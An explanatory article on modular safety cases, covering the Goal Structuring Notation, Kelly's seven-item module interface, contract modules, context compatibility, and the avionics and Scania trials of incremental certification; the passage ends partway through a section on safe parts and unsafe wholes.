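# Modular safety cases: composing assurance arguments from separable modules

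## Safety cases and the idea of an argument module

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In the UK, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before a regulator will approve them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. An "assurance case" is the same kind of argument about any property, such as security. A modular safety case divides the argument into parts with declared interfaces, so that engineers can write, review or replace one part without revisiting the rest.

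The argument in a safety case matters as much as the evidence, because test results and failure analyses don't by themselves explain why the system should be considered safe enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence supports the claim without making it certain. A reviewer therefore has to judge each step, and the steps are hard to find in long stretches of prose. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the same paper calls the most commonly used notation for safety arguments, lays out the steps as a diagram.

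### A small argument in GSN

GSN has six main elements, and the following argument uses five of them. The argument is adapted from fragments in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference definition of the notation.

| Element | Shape in the diagram | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The system is acceptably safe to operate |
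| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over all hazards |
| Context C1 | Rounded rectangle | Hazard list |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | The list contains every credible hazard |
| Goals G2 and G3 | Rectangles | Hazard 1 mitigated; hazard 2 mitigated |
| Solutions Sn1 and Sn2 | Circles | Evidence for hazard 1; evidence for hazard 2 |

A goal is a claim that the argument must support. The strategy explains how the author gets from the top goal to the sub-goals, here by taking the hazards one at a time. A solution is a reference to a piece of evidence, such as a fault tree or a test report, rather than a fix for a problem. The sixth element, the justification, records why the author thought a claim or strategy was acceptable.

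Solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and run from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its solution. Hollow arrowheads mean "in the context of" and run from S1 to C1 and A1. Context attached to an element also applies to everything beneath it, so the hazard list applies to both G2 and G3. The whole argument is that the system is acceptably safe if both hazards are under control and the list is complete. A reviewer who knows of a third hazard can see that A1 is the element to challenge. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns users that drawing an argument does not make it sound, though it does make the steps easier to dispute.

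Researchers at York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument and on goal-based methods for writing software requirements. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked in 2000 for an extension to cover modular safety cases. Tim Kelly of York supplied it in a May 2001 report, *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, and the UK's Industrial Avionics Working Group later revised the method in trial use. A group of users from industry and universities issued the notation as a community standard in November 2011, followed by version 2 in January 2018 and version 3 in May 2021. Version 3 was still the latest listed on the Safety-Critical Systems Club's web page, *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard*, in May 2026.

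### The certification problem in avionics

The request of 2000 arose from a change in how aircraft computer hardware is arranged. In older, "federated" designs, each system had its own hardware, and this physical isolation let engineers analyse each system's safety separately. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), many applications share hardware, and engineers can add, move or replace them over the aircraft's life, potentially while the system is running. Kelly's later paper, *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, describes how a failure in one application can spread to others through shared memory or a shared data bus.

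Certification had assumed a complete, fixed design, for which the manufacturer wrote a safety case and submitted it for acceptance at a single point in time. Kelly saw two ways of keeping to this practice for an IMA system. The manufacturer could argue the safety of every possible configuration in advance, but ten applications that can each run on any of four processors allow 4^10, or 1,048,576, arrangements. Kelly judged this approach infeasibly expensive for all but a small number of processors and functions. Many of those arrangements would resemble one another, and his later paper suggests arguing over whole classes of them, which he calls blueprints. Alternatively, the manufacturer could argue for one configuration and write a new safety case whenever it changed, but this gives up the flexibility that was the reason for choosing IMA.

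Kelly notes that large parts of a conventional safety case often do not need to be reassessed after a change, but engineers find it hard to justify skipping them because a single undivided argument does not show where the effects of the change stop. He proposes dividing the argument along the same lines as the system, with boundaries explicit enough for a certifier to accept that a change on one side does not affect the other.

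Dividing a safety case by application requires an argument that the infrastructure keeps the applications from interfering with one another, for instance that the hardware separates their memory. This argument does not belong to any single application. Without it, an engineer cannot justify treating two applications separately, however good the argument for each.

### Dividing the argument

Engineers were dividing safety cases into parts well before 2001. The UK's Defence Standard 00-55 required a software safety case as part of the equipment's safety case, and British train operators, station operators and infrastructure controllers each submitted their own. Kelly cites these precedents in the later paper. His contribution was to define what a part consists of and to list what its author must declare at its boundary.

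He divides any safety case into four parts: objectives, argument, evidence and context. The objectives are the safety requirements, and the argument shows how the evidence meets them. The evidence comes from study, analysis and test, and the context defines the basis on which the argument holds. A module consists of these four parts for one aspect of the safety case.

A safety argument can be divided into modules in two directions. In vertical partitioning, the claims in one argument serve as the objectives of another. In Kelly's example, a system safety case contains claims about the safety of the system's software, and those claims become the objectives of the software safety case, which sits below the system case and supports it.

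In horizontal partitioning, one argument supplies the assumed context of another. Kelly's example uses two claims: that all system hazards have been identified, and that all identified system hazards have been sufficiently mitigated. The argument for mitigation assumes that the hazard list is complete, and a separate module contains the argument for its completeness. In the small GSN argument above, that module would replace assumption A1.

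The two cuts fail in different ways. If the software team cannot support a claim that the system case needs, the gap is visible as an unsupported goal. A gap in the hazard list is much harder to notice from inside the mitigation argument. Every goal may have a solution, with excellent evidence for every listed hazard, and the system can still be dangerous because of a hazard that nobody listed. Contextual dependencies therefore need to be declared at least as carefully as supporting ones, and this shapes the interface that Kelly then defines.

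### The seven items of the interface

Kelly's module interface has seven items. He illustrates it with the top-level argument for an imaginary System X, which has three safety-related functions, A, B and C.

| Item | Entry for the System X module |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives addressed by the module | System X is acceptably safe |
| 2. Evidence presented within the module | None |
| 3. Context defined within the module | The list of System X's safety-related functions |
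| 4. Arguments requiring support from other modules | Function C is acceptably safe |
| 5. Reliance on objectives addressed elsewhere | All functions are independent; function A is acceptably safe; function B is acceptably safe |
| 6. Reliance on evidence presented elsewhere | None |
| 7. Reliance on context defined elsewhere | None |

Item 1 shows other engineers what they can use the module for. For example, the interface for an argument about one piece of functionality must list the safety claims about that functionality that the module supports.

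Items 2 and 3 make it possible to check the modules against each other. Every safety analysis contains a model of the system and simplifying assumptions, and two analyses that are each reasonable may rest on models that cannot both be right. The context in item 3 includes the assumed operating conditions, the interfaces with other systems, how long and how often the system runs, and the criteria for tolerable risk. Kelly wants all of it stated at the module's boundary, wherever in the argument it first appears, because the modules have to be consistent as a set.

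Item 4 lists claims that the module relies on but that still need support from elsewhere. For example, part of a software argument may depend on the reliability of the input sensors, and the author of the software module may not yet know who will make the hardware argument for it. Listing the claim keeps it from being overlooked. Item 5 is for cases where the author already knows which module contains the supporting argument. In Kelly's example, a team justifies developing its software to a particular level of integrity partly by claiming that an effective hardware interlock exists, and that claim is argued in the hardware module. (In GSN the author records such a reference as an "away goal".) Items 6 and 7 do the same for evidence and context that belong to another known module, much as programmers declare which other software modules their code uses.

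Kelly compares this arrangement to the rely-guarantee method of specifying software, in which a programmer states what an operation will achieve if certain conditions hold. Similarly, a safety case module guarantees item 1 as long as items 4 to 7 are satisfied and nothing in the other modules contradicts items 2 and 3.

The table for System X shows that the module contains no evidence. Its claim that System X is safe depends on four claims from outside the module, and one of them, the safety of function C, still has no argument anywhere. The independence claim is especially important because arguing function by function only works if a fault in A cannot upset B. A certifier can learn all this from the interface without reading the argument.

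### A grey box

Software designers often prefer black-box interfaces, which hide everything internal. Kelly concedes that a black-box interface would be simpler, but he rejects it. He describes his own interface as a "grey box", which hides only some of the internals.

Item 1 need not list every goal, because an argument of any size contains many intermediate claims that interest only its author. The author marks the goals that other modules may rely on, which are now called public goals. They can sit at any level of the argument. But Kelly requires the author to expose every item of context and evidence, and he counts assumptions and justifications as context.

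The asymmetry makes sense because hidden elements differ in the harm they can do. If no other module relies on an internal goal, its author can change it without affecting anyone else, as long as the public goals still hold. But a hidden assumption can cause harm even if no other module refers to it, because it may be false when the module is used in new surroundings. However, an interface that lists every assumption and every piece of evidence in a large module may be almost as long as the module itself.

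Kelly cites the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, as a case of unsafe reuse caused by assumptions that nobody had exposed. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the launcher veered off its path at about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). It had completely lost its guidance and attitude information. The board traced this loss to specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and orientation, according to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996). The guidance software was the same as on the earlier Ariane 4, which had different acceleration, according to This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*.

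The example is only indirect evidence for his interface. The engineers reused software, not a module of a safety case, and the board also found fault with the tests and reviews, which included no adequate analysis of the inertial system or of the complete flight control system. Better testing might have caught the mismatch without any declared interface. Still, the same mechanism applies to safety case modules. The software was acceptable in one setting but was reused in another where its assumptions no longer held.

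Version 3 of the GSN standard is more permissive than Kelly's report. By default, a module's interface contains its public goals, the goals that need outside support, the context relevant to both, and any references to other modules. Relevant context includes all context in scope for a goal, even if it is attached elsewhere in the argument. The two schemes differ most on evidence. Kelly wanted the interface to show every solution, whereas the default interface in version 3 includes only the solutions that the module's author has chosen to make public.

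A module may also have several interfaces. In an example from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), the author of a system module publishes one interface for the hardware developer and another for the software developer, each containing only the safety requirements allocated to that developer. These narrower interfaces may omit goals, but they should include the related context for every goal they keep. The standard's summary of changes from version 2 gives a commercial motive, which is to protect intellectual property when a manufacturer integrates third-party products.

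In his later paper, Kelly says that some vendors of real-time operating systems for safety-critical use offer customers only a "certification pack" of raw evidence, which he likens to handing a house buyer the building materials. Customers would rather have a partly built safety case, with claims about memory separation and scheduling already argued, and a vendor is more likely to supply one if it need not reveal how the product works inside. But if the vendor keeps its evidence private, the manufacturer who buys the product cannot check from the interface alone whether the vendor's analyses fit its own.

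Version 3 makes the module's author responsible for the accuracy of the interface. The author must therefore judge which context is relevant to someone else's system, perhaps without having seen that system. Kelly's rule of exposing everything removes the need for this judgement but makes the interface longer. Neither rule helps with an assumption that the author didn't recognise as one and so never wrote into the argument.

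## Joining modules with away goals and contracts

Kelly's interface lists what each module offers and needs. Kelly also gives three steps for joining two modules into one argument, where module A sits higher in the safety case and module B is meant to support it.

1. **Match the goals.** The engineer compares the goals in A that need support with the goals that B addresses, then makes the same comparison in the other direction.
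2. **Check consistency.** If any goals match, the engineer checks that the context and evidence in B do not contradict those in A.
3. **Resolve the cross-references.** Wherever one module refers to a goal, context or piece of evidence in the other, the engineer confirms that it exists there.

Kelly concedes that the consistency check is easy to state but hard to satisfy. In one of his examples, the same component failure appears in both a failure modes and effects analysis, which works from component failures to their consequences, and a fault tree, which works from a system failure back to its causes. The two analysts may have modelled that failure in contradictory ways. In another example, the evidence in one module assumes that two parts of the system are independent, while the system model in another module shows a dependency between them.

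Module B may supply only part of what A needs. Kelly lets engineers add further modules one at a time, in any order, by joining each to the result so far. Comparing modules only in pairs could miss conflicts. For example, if the safety arguments for three applications each assume at least 40% of a shared processor's time, any two applications can have it, but all three together would need at least 120%.

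The Assurance Case Working Group, a volunteer group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), now maintains the notation. Its current standard, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), keeps Kelly's steps and adds a fourth, checking that the matched goals give enough support. If they don't, the engineer looks for other goals to make up the difference.

The wording of a goal affects how easily it can be matched. Kelly advises authors to state the least they will accept, because another module can more easily exceed a minimum than meet an ambitious target. He also wants a needed goal to describe an outcome, such as memory separation, without specifying the mechanism, so that arguments from several suppliers could satisfy it.

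Goal matching works only for declared needs. In his later paper, Kelly warns of safety objectives "falling down the cracks" because each subsystem's safety case author assumes that another author is dealing with them. No module's interface then lists the objective as needing support, so the modules can pass every check while the safety case is incomplete.

### How System X refers to other modules

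Kelly's top-level module for System X relies on four claims from outside the module, three about the safety of functions A, B and C and one about their independence. The example shows three ways to mark such claims in a diagram.

For function B, the author uses an **away goal**, which repeats the text of a specific goal in another module and names that module. For function A, the author states the goal in the top-level module and puts a **module reference** beneath it, which names the module containing the supporting argument but not a specific goal within it. For function C, the author leaves an **undeveloped goal**, with a diamond beneath it to show that it still needs support.

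The independence claim is also an away goal, but a line with a hollow arrowhead connects it to the strategy as context. Authors can use an away goal as context wherever a one-sentence justification would not be enough. Kelly's example is a reliability argument that carries over results from elsewhere. The decision to carry them over may need its own argument, and an away goal points the reader to it.

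Kelly also draws a summary diagram with one symbol per module. The top-level module has supporting links to the modules for functions A and B and a contextual link to the independence module. Function C doesn't appear because it has no module yet, so a reader who looked only at the summary would not learn that one of the three functions has no safety argument.

### Visible links and flexible links

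The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, tried this notation on a real aircraft system. The group's 2007 paper, *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reported that none of the options was ideal. Kelly co-wrote it, so the paper partly revises his own method.

An undeveloped goal doesn't specify which module will support it. If a new supplier takes over, the engineer can update the separate record that links the two modules without changing the module that contains the goal. However, the diamond that marks the goal as undeveloped looks the same whether another team will support the goal or its own author hasn't finished. The diamond also stays in the diagram after the teams have agreed on the support, so the goal still looks unsupported and the reader can't tell where to find the argument.

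A module reference makes the link visible, but the author has to decide in advance which module will provide the support. Someone writing about an application may have no reason to know how the rest of the safety case is organised. The symbol's meaning has also changed. The avionics group used it to mean that one or more goals in the named module would provide the support, whereas in version 3 it means that the module's entire argument does.

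An away goal is the most specific kind of reference, because it names both the module and the goal. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, warn that any change to the supporting module then forces a change to the module that cites it. This seems too strong as a general rule, because the citation is still correct if a team replaces a test report and the goal above it keeps its wording and context. The warning makes more sense where documents cite one another by version number. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that a new version of one document may require revisions to all the linked ones, and suggests keeping the version numbers in a separate index.

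### From contract tables to contract modules

In Kelly's approach, a table called a **safety case contract** records the link between modules. When someone later changes or replaces a module, engineers can use the contract to check whether the combined argument still holds.

The avionics group's main example concerns applications that share a computing architecture. The applications module contains the goal that the architecture prevents undesired communications between applications, meaning any communication outside the predefined mechanisms. The author of that module doesn't need to know how the architecture does this. The architecture module offers a goal about partitioning, which keeps applications in separate compartments of the computer. Filled in for this example, Kelly's table would look roughly like this:

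| Part of the contract | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Participant modules | Applications; Architecture |
| Goals matched | "No undesired communications", required by Applications; "Partitioning", provided by Architecture |
| Context and evidence held to be consistent | The context and evidence of both modules |
| Cross-references resolved | None |

Fenn and colleagues found such tables difficult in practice because it was unclear what a table should cover and hard to fit the necessary information into it. The tables also have no place to explain why partitioning prevents undesired communications. That explanation may need a strategy with its own assumptions, just as a step within a module might. Because the tables are separate from the GSN diagrams, a reader of the diagrams cannot see the links.

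The group therefore proposed the **contract module**, a short GSN argument that connects a goal needing support to the goals that support it. In the applications module, the goal about communications now points to a symbol for "Contract Z". Contract Z has the communications goal at the top and the partitioning goal at the bottom, both as away goals with their context attached. Between them are a strategy and a justification for the step.

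If another supplier later provides the separation, the engineer rewrites Contract Z and leaves the applications module unchanged. A reader can still trace the goal through the contract to its support. Before the contract exists, the author can mark the goal as "to be supported by contract", which distinguishes it from unfinished work. However, the contract is an extra argument to write, review and keep up to date.

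GSN normally forbids putting support beneath an away goal, because an away goal is only a reference to a goal in another module, where that goal may already have a different argument or none. Version 3 makes an exception only for contract modules. The away goal at the top of a contract stands for a goal that has no support anywhere else, so its argument belongs in the contract. That goal must not also have support in its home module, and the goal at the bottom of the contract must have adequate support in its own home module.

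Version 3 still permits tables as well as contract modules, and recommends a contract module where the needed goal and the offered goal do not match exactly. It treats even a plain away goal as an implicit contract, ideally with a table to confirm that the engineer has considered every part of the interfaces.

The choice of public goals affects how easily engineers can write contracts. Fenn and colleagues want as few public goals as possible, to make changes easier to assess, but a module with few public goals is harder to reuse. The engineer who joins the modules may need to look at private goals and ask for one to be made public. Only the module's owner should be able to make that change.

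### Partitions p and q

In the group's simplified architecture module, the partitioning goal appears to apply to all partitions, but a context lower in the argument limits the support to partitions p and q. Context in GSN normally applies downwards, so an engineer who collected only the context at or above the partitioning goal would miss the limit.

Fenn and colleagues therefore treat the two goals in a contract differently. For the needed goal, the engineer collects the context attached to it and the context inherited from its parents. For the offered goal, the engineer must also search the argument below it for anything that narrows its scope. The architecture team could have made this search unnecessary by wording the goal as "partitions p and q are separated", but an engineer working with another company's module cannot assume such precise wording. If the interface also omits the limit,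 the engineer may be unable to discover it.

Suppose the applications module covers a navigation application in partition p and a display application in partition q. The architecture argument covers this pair, which is the only one. The manufacturer then adds a maintenance recorder in partition r. There are now three pairs, p–q, p–r and q–r, but the architecture argument still covers only p–q.

The needed goal applies to all the applications, so the contract fails, even though the wording of both goals is unchanged and the evidence for p and q is as strong as before. The row that matches the two goals in a contract table would also look the same. The recorder may be safe, but no argument shows that it is. Engineers could extend the partitioning analysis to r or find another module that covers the two new pairs.

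Version 3 has a similar example, in which a goal requires a property to hold seven days a week, but the context of the supporting goal restricts it to Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid no matter how strong the evidence for weekdays is.

### How contexts must fit together

Kelly's report requires the collective context of the joined modules to be consistent. In his example of a conflict, one module's argument assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another's assumes 20–30°C. He advises authors not to restrict context unnecessarily. He compares a module to a mains adaptor, which is useful in more places if its maker has qualified it for 110 to 250 volts.

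Fenn and colleagues reply that agreeing the consistency of all this context can be "extremely problematic". Consistency is easiest to show when two contexts match, but contexts from independent teams in different technical fields rarely do. For example, the architecture module's context may refer to operating system modes that the applications team knows nothing about, yet partitioning may still meet that team's need. The engineer has to show that the offered goal satisfies the needed goal within the context that the needed goal inherits. The joined argument is unsound unless all the modules' contexts can be true together.

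These requirements are easy to confuse, but an example with temperature ranges helps to distinguish them. Suppose an application needs memory separation at 10–20°C and a hardware module offers it over one of the following ranges.

| Range offered | Can both contexts be true together? | Does the offer meet the need? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–25°C | Yes | Yes |
| 15–30°C | Yes, from 15 to 20°C | No, there is no support below 15°C |
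| 20–30°C | Yes, but only at exactly 20°C | No |
| 25–30°C | No | No |

The 5–25°C offer is valid although the two ranges don't match. Kelly's example, the 20–30°C offer, would technically pass a test of whether both contexts can be true together. The partitions fail in the same way as the 15–30°C offer, because the architecture argument covers only part of what the applications module needs. Checking that all the contexts can be true together still matters with more than two modules, such as the three applications that each assume 40% of a processor.

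For the operating-system modes, the engineer would have to show that partitioning works in every mode in which the applications run. If a maintenance mode turns partitioning off while the applications keep running, the contract fails, and the engineer could not detect this from the context of the applications module alone.

Kelly's report and the later paper disagree less than they first appear to. Kelly asked that contexts not contradict one another, but did not require them to be identical. The group kept that condition and added that the offer must cover the need. They gave no general method for showing this, and listed context compatibility as a complex issue that "requires further work". In their other paper, Fenn and colleagues add that making modules generic enough for reuse has its own costs, which teams should weigh against the savings.

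Version 3 leaves the judgement to engineers. An author who cites an away goal asserts both that it supports the goal above it and that the two goals' contexts are consistent. The diagram shows the support but not the assertion of consistency. In the standard's example of a contract module, by contrast, the consistency of the contexts is a separate goal with an argument in its own module, where a reviewer can challenge it.

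The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that recording context is perhaps the most critical part of using modular GSN effectively. It suggests checklists based on well-known errors, such as mismatched units of measurement, but warns that some errors are subtler. For example, a team may have gathered evidence on a test processor that runs at a different speed from the product's processor.

Software could do some of the checking. *OntoGSN* (2025) describes a machine-readable form of GSN that supports consistency checks between the contexts or assumptions of connected modules. Such a tool could plausibly compare two temperature ranges if engineers had entered them as numbers, but it could not detect the limit to partitions p and q if the architecture team had never written it down.

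### Circular support

Because Kelly's goal matching runs in both directions, two modules can support each other. Kelly notes that this does not by itself make the argument circular, since the links may belong to separate branches.

Suppose an application's safety argument relies on the operating system to keep its memory separate from that of other applications, and the operating system's argument relies on a claim that the application never requests more than a fixed amount of memory. If engineers can establish that limit from the application's code alone, this mutual reliance is harmless. But if the argument for the limit assumes memory separation, and the argument for memory separation assumes the limit, neither claim has independent support and both could be false.

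Version 3 lets modules support each other as long as the combined argument contains no loop. To check for loops, the engineer has to trace the support from goal to goal, because a single line between two modules in the summary diagram may stand for many links between their goals, and Kelly's interface does not show which of the offered goals depend on which of the needed ones. This may mean asking a supplier to reveal parts of the argument that it would rather keep private.

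## Containing the effects of change, and the avionics trial

The number of safety case modules that a later change affects depends on where engineers put the boundaries between them. Kelly calls the division into modules and the dependencies between them the **safety case architecture**, and he takes much of his advice on choosing one from software design. Each module should cover closely related objectives and refer to other modules as little as possible. Arguments that are likely to change, such as those about individual applications, should be in separate modules from arguments that will probably stay the same, such as those about the operating system. Boundaries should also follow the division of work between teams and companies, so that each module has a clear owner.

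### Local, non-local and architectural change

Kelly's example is a system that runs two applications, A and B. The top module of its safety case contains the argument that the whole system is safe. Three other modules support it, covering A, B, and the interactions between them. The modules for A and B also refer to the interaction module as context, because the argument for each application relies on the assumption that it can interact safely with the other.

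Kelly considers three changes to this system and sorts them into classes from an existing method for evaluating software architectures.

| Change | Modules that need revision | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers rewrite A, which still meets its obligations to the other modules | Application A | Local |
| Engineers rewrite A, which now interacts with B differently | Application A; interactions | Non-local |
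| Engineers change how the system manages memory, which allows new unintended interactions | Interactions; possibly A, B and the top module | Architectural |

The amount of new code doesn't reliably indicate the class of a change. A complete rewrite of A can be a local change, and a small adjustment to memory management can be an architectural one. The class may also be unclear until engineers have done some of the work. In the second case, they can leave B's module unchanged only if the revised interaction argument still gives B the same assurances.

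### Kelly's estimates for avionics

Kelly also designed a larger architecture for integrated modular avionics by reworking C. H. Pygott's generic safety argument for avionic systems. He separates arguments about the shared platform, which ideally remain valid whichever applications the aircraft carries, from arguments that depend on a particular set of applications. The platform arguments include those that the compiler works correctly and that applications can't corrupt one another's memory. The others include an argument for each application and one for how the applications interact.

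An interaction between applications can require both specific and reusable safety arguments. Suppose application A sends a value to application B over a data bus. A might send the wrong value, and engineers have to argue about that possibility for each pair of communicating applications. The bus might also corrupt a correct value, but they can argue about the bus once and reuse the result. They can also make general arguments about many unintended interactions. For example, a memory management unit can stop one application from overwriting another's memory, and a scheduler can stop it from using another's processor time. A harder case, which Kelly takes from a European railway standard, is a failed processor that floods a shared bus with messages. The interaction is unintended, but it happens through an intended connection.

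Kelly estimates the effect of two changes on this architecture:

- **Modifying application A.** Engineers update the module for A. The other 13 modules are unaffected if the interface of A's module stays the same.
- **Adding application C.** Engineers write a module for C and update the modules for interactions and for the specific configuration. The other 12 modules are unaffected if the interface of the interaction module stays the same.

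Both counts imply 14 modules before the change. Kelly calls the figures "illustrative examples". He counted modules in an architecture he had designed and did not time anyone making a change. The number of modules is also only a rough indication of the work involved. If ten applications already share the platform, an eleventh creates ten new pairs that might interact, and the analysis of all ten pairs falls within one module. Kelly gives no count for a new type of hardware, but he expects changes to the hardware argument and to others that deal with specific hardware, such as the argument about the integrity of communications.

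A module unaffected by a change saves money only if the certifier agrees not to examine it again. Kelly therefore argues that the certification process has to change, so that a manufacturer gets credit for showing that the contracts between modules still hold.

### Testing an architecture before building it

It is hard to tell by inspection whether an architecture will contain the effects of future changes. Kelly recommends listing the credible changes over the system's life and working through how each would affect the modules. Bates, Bate and McDermid, in *High Level Organization of Safety Arguments*, give an example in which the first proposal failed this kind of test.

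Their proposal divided the safety case for a computer system into a software module and a hardware module, which was easy to understand and matched the way many standards divide the subject. However, they expected so many links between the two modules that the division would not work well over the long term. They therefore added a third module for arguments that depend on both software and hardware, such as those about run-time behaviour and the compiler. They predicted that a change of hardware would strongly affect the hardware module, weakly affect the shared module and not affect the software module, provided the new hardware doesn't create new system hazards to which the software contributes. Like Kelly's figures, this prediction is an engineering judgement.

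### The working group's process

The Industrial Avionics Working Group set out to make this approach practical. According to Fenn and colleagues, the member companies had found through analysis that the cost of re-certifying all but the most trivial changes depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead. This is the aim of **incremental certification**, in which engineers seek re-approval only for the parts of a safety case that a change affects, and a modular safety case was the first step towards it.

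Engineers begin by selecting likely changes. In the trial, these included new requirements from the Ministry of Defence, air and ground crews or regulators, changes in how the aircraft was used, fixes for faults, and replacements for obsolete hardware. The software tools used to maintain the system could also become obsolete. Because there are too many possible combinations of changes to analyse, engineers narrow them down by likelihood, size, frequency, complexity and relationship to safety.

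They then set the module boundaries to contain the selected changes. The group found that this often involved trade-offs, because different changes may favour different boundaries, and the best boundary for the safety case may not suit the design. It recommended assessing the design and the safety case architecture together and revising both as necessary.

Next, engineers record what each software element provides and what it needs to do so. Finally, they write an argument for each module and join the modules using the contract modules the group had developed. Many of the modules contain only claims about a component's properties, not about safety, and the safety argument for the system exists only once engineers have joined the modules.

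### Dependencies and guarantees

The group calls the record for each element a **dependency-guarantee relationship**. It states that the element guarantees a property provided that the listed dependencies are met. Fenn and colleagues illustrate how these relationships link together with two software elements, A and B:

- A guarantees G1 if D1 is met.
- B guarantees G2 if D2 and D3 are both met.
- G1 meets D2.

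So G2 holds if D1 and D3 are met. D2 no longer needs separate support, because A provides it, but B's guarantee now depends on D1, a condition on a different element. D3 still needs support from elsewhere. In a real system, the chain continues through many elements.

A change can also spread along the chain. If a supplier replaces A with a version that provides G1 under the same condition, the argument for G2 still holds. If the new version also needs D4, G2 depends on D4 as well, even though B has not changed.

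*Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, applies the method to a fuel gauge system from the Swedish lorry manufacturer Scania. One block of software estimates the fuel level in the tank, and another turns on a warning when the level falls below 7% of capacity. The warning block has four dependencies: it must receive the fuel estimate, which the first block guarantees to provide, each of two software ports must be available, and the estimation block must be correctly configured.

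None of the four dependencies requires the estimate to be accurate. If the estimation block reported a half-full tank when the tank was almost empty, all four could be met and the driver would get no warning. The example is simplified, and the system's other safety requirements include a limit on the gauge's error. Even so, it shows that a chain can be logically correct but omit an important dependency.

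Software engineers reason in the same way with assume-guarantee contracts, which resemble the rely-guarantee method that Kelly compared with his module interface. When engineers write these contracts in a formal language, software can check whether some components' guarantees satisfy the assumptions of others. In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate give the example of a contract guaranteeing that a task takes no more than one millisecond. Its assumptions are a specific compiler with optimisation turned off, a specific processor running at 200 ± 4 MHz with its caches disabled, and no interruptions. A change to any of these could invalidate the guarantee even if the task's source code stays the same.

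Graydon and Bate object to methods that treat such a list of assumptions as complete. A formal model may oversimplify the real world, and developers can't reliably list everything their software relies on. For instance, a developer might not think to mention that a component briefly suspends all interrupts, because this was harmless in the original system, but in another system it could delay something urgent. They conclude that engineers must still analyse the safety of each component within the complete system, even if all its stated assumptions hold. This seems right, and it limits how much work a reusable module can save.

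### What the trial tested

The Ministry of Defence funded the working group to try the process on the mission computer of an aircraft the Ministry was buying from BAE Systems. The computer used a modular design compatible with ASAAC, a set of military avionics standards. Engineers wrote a full-scale modular safety case for the software while the project continued with its conventional safety case. This kept the risk to the project low, and the modular version could replace the conventional one once the technique was mature.

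The trial covered only software because the conventional safety case it paralleled did too. The engineers identified the dependencies by hand from an existing design. Fenn and colleagues considered this adequate for the level of assurance needed, but said that higher-risk systems would require a more formal method. Because the design already existed, the trial couldn't test their belief that the process brings greater benefits when engineers start it early.

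The trial's most important limit is that it did not test incremental certification, which the group was still developing. It therefore provides no direct evidence about the main expected benefit, cheaper re-approval after a change. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the trial showed that a modular approach is feasible for this type of system. Their 2007 paper gives no measured saving, and they acknowledge that the approach requires extra analysis at the start.

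In the trial, as the number of modules grew, the links between them made the overall argument hard to follow. The group therefore placed each module inside one containing module and allowed references only between modules with the same container, which it found helped to manage the complexity.

Fenn and colleagues also give five criteria for deciding whether a project is suitable:

- **Expected changes.** Engineers can predict a manageable set of changes, and a modular safety case would reduce their effects enough to repay the extra initial work.
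- **Reuse.** The project can reuse components and their arguments in compatible contexts, at a cost that is lower than the benefit.
- **Modularity.** The design allows separate arguments about its parts, and engineers can show to the required level of assurance that the parts don't interfere with one another.
- **Off-the-shelf components.** Vendors will provide enough information to show that their products are suitable, and preferably a safety case module.
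- **Size and complexity.** The system is large enough for the possible savings to matter.

A small system that nobody expects to change would gain little from a modular safety case, although modules might still help a team share the work. A suitable project also needs a supportive customer, adequate software tools and trained staff.

### A change that crossed the boundaries

The group refined its process in further trials and issued a fuller description in 2012. Jaradat and colleagues summarise the process in eight steps. The first four produce the modular safety case. In the last four, engineers assess the impact of a change, revise the affected modules, join them again and appraise the result.

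In 2015, Jaradat and colleagues criticised the process for giving too little guidance on handling change. Its worked example showed the results of an impact analysis without explaining how to carry one out. This is a serious gap because the group used modules mainly to limit the impact of change.

They use the Scania system to show what such an analysis might involve. The proposed change is a new feature that tells the driver how far the lorry can travel before it runs out of fuel. To make room for it without altering the timing and memory budgets, engineers would move the low-fuel warning into the estimation software and give the new feature the freed capacity.

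The paper lists effects on three of the five modules in the simplified safety case. Two safety requirements need to be broken down differently. The warning module is no longer separate, and part of the integration-testing argument becomes doubtful because its evidence comes from an older version of the software. The list leaves out the estimation module, which would presumably also need revision because it takes over the warning task. The change would then affect four of the five modules, even though it was predicted before the module boundaries were chosen. One small example can't show how often this happens, but it contrasts with Kelly's estimate of 13 unaffected modules.

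Jaradat and colleagues propose labelling each piece of evidence with its version and the versions of the software and other inputs used to produce it. If the software moves from version 3.2 to 3.3, engineers can find every test result that still refers to 3.2. They had not yet built a tool to automate these checks. The labels show which evidence might be out of date, but an engineer still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

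### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

A common objection to modular safety cases is that a system can be dangerous even if each part is safe. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, accept the premise. Citing the accident researchers Charles Perrow and Nancy Leveson, they say that safety is a property of the whole system, and that independent component failures pose relatively low risks in safety-critical systems.

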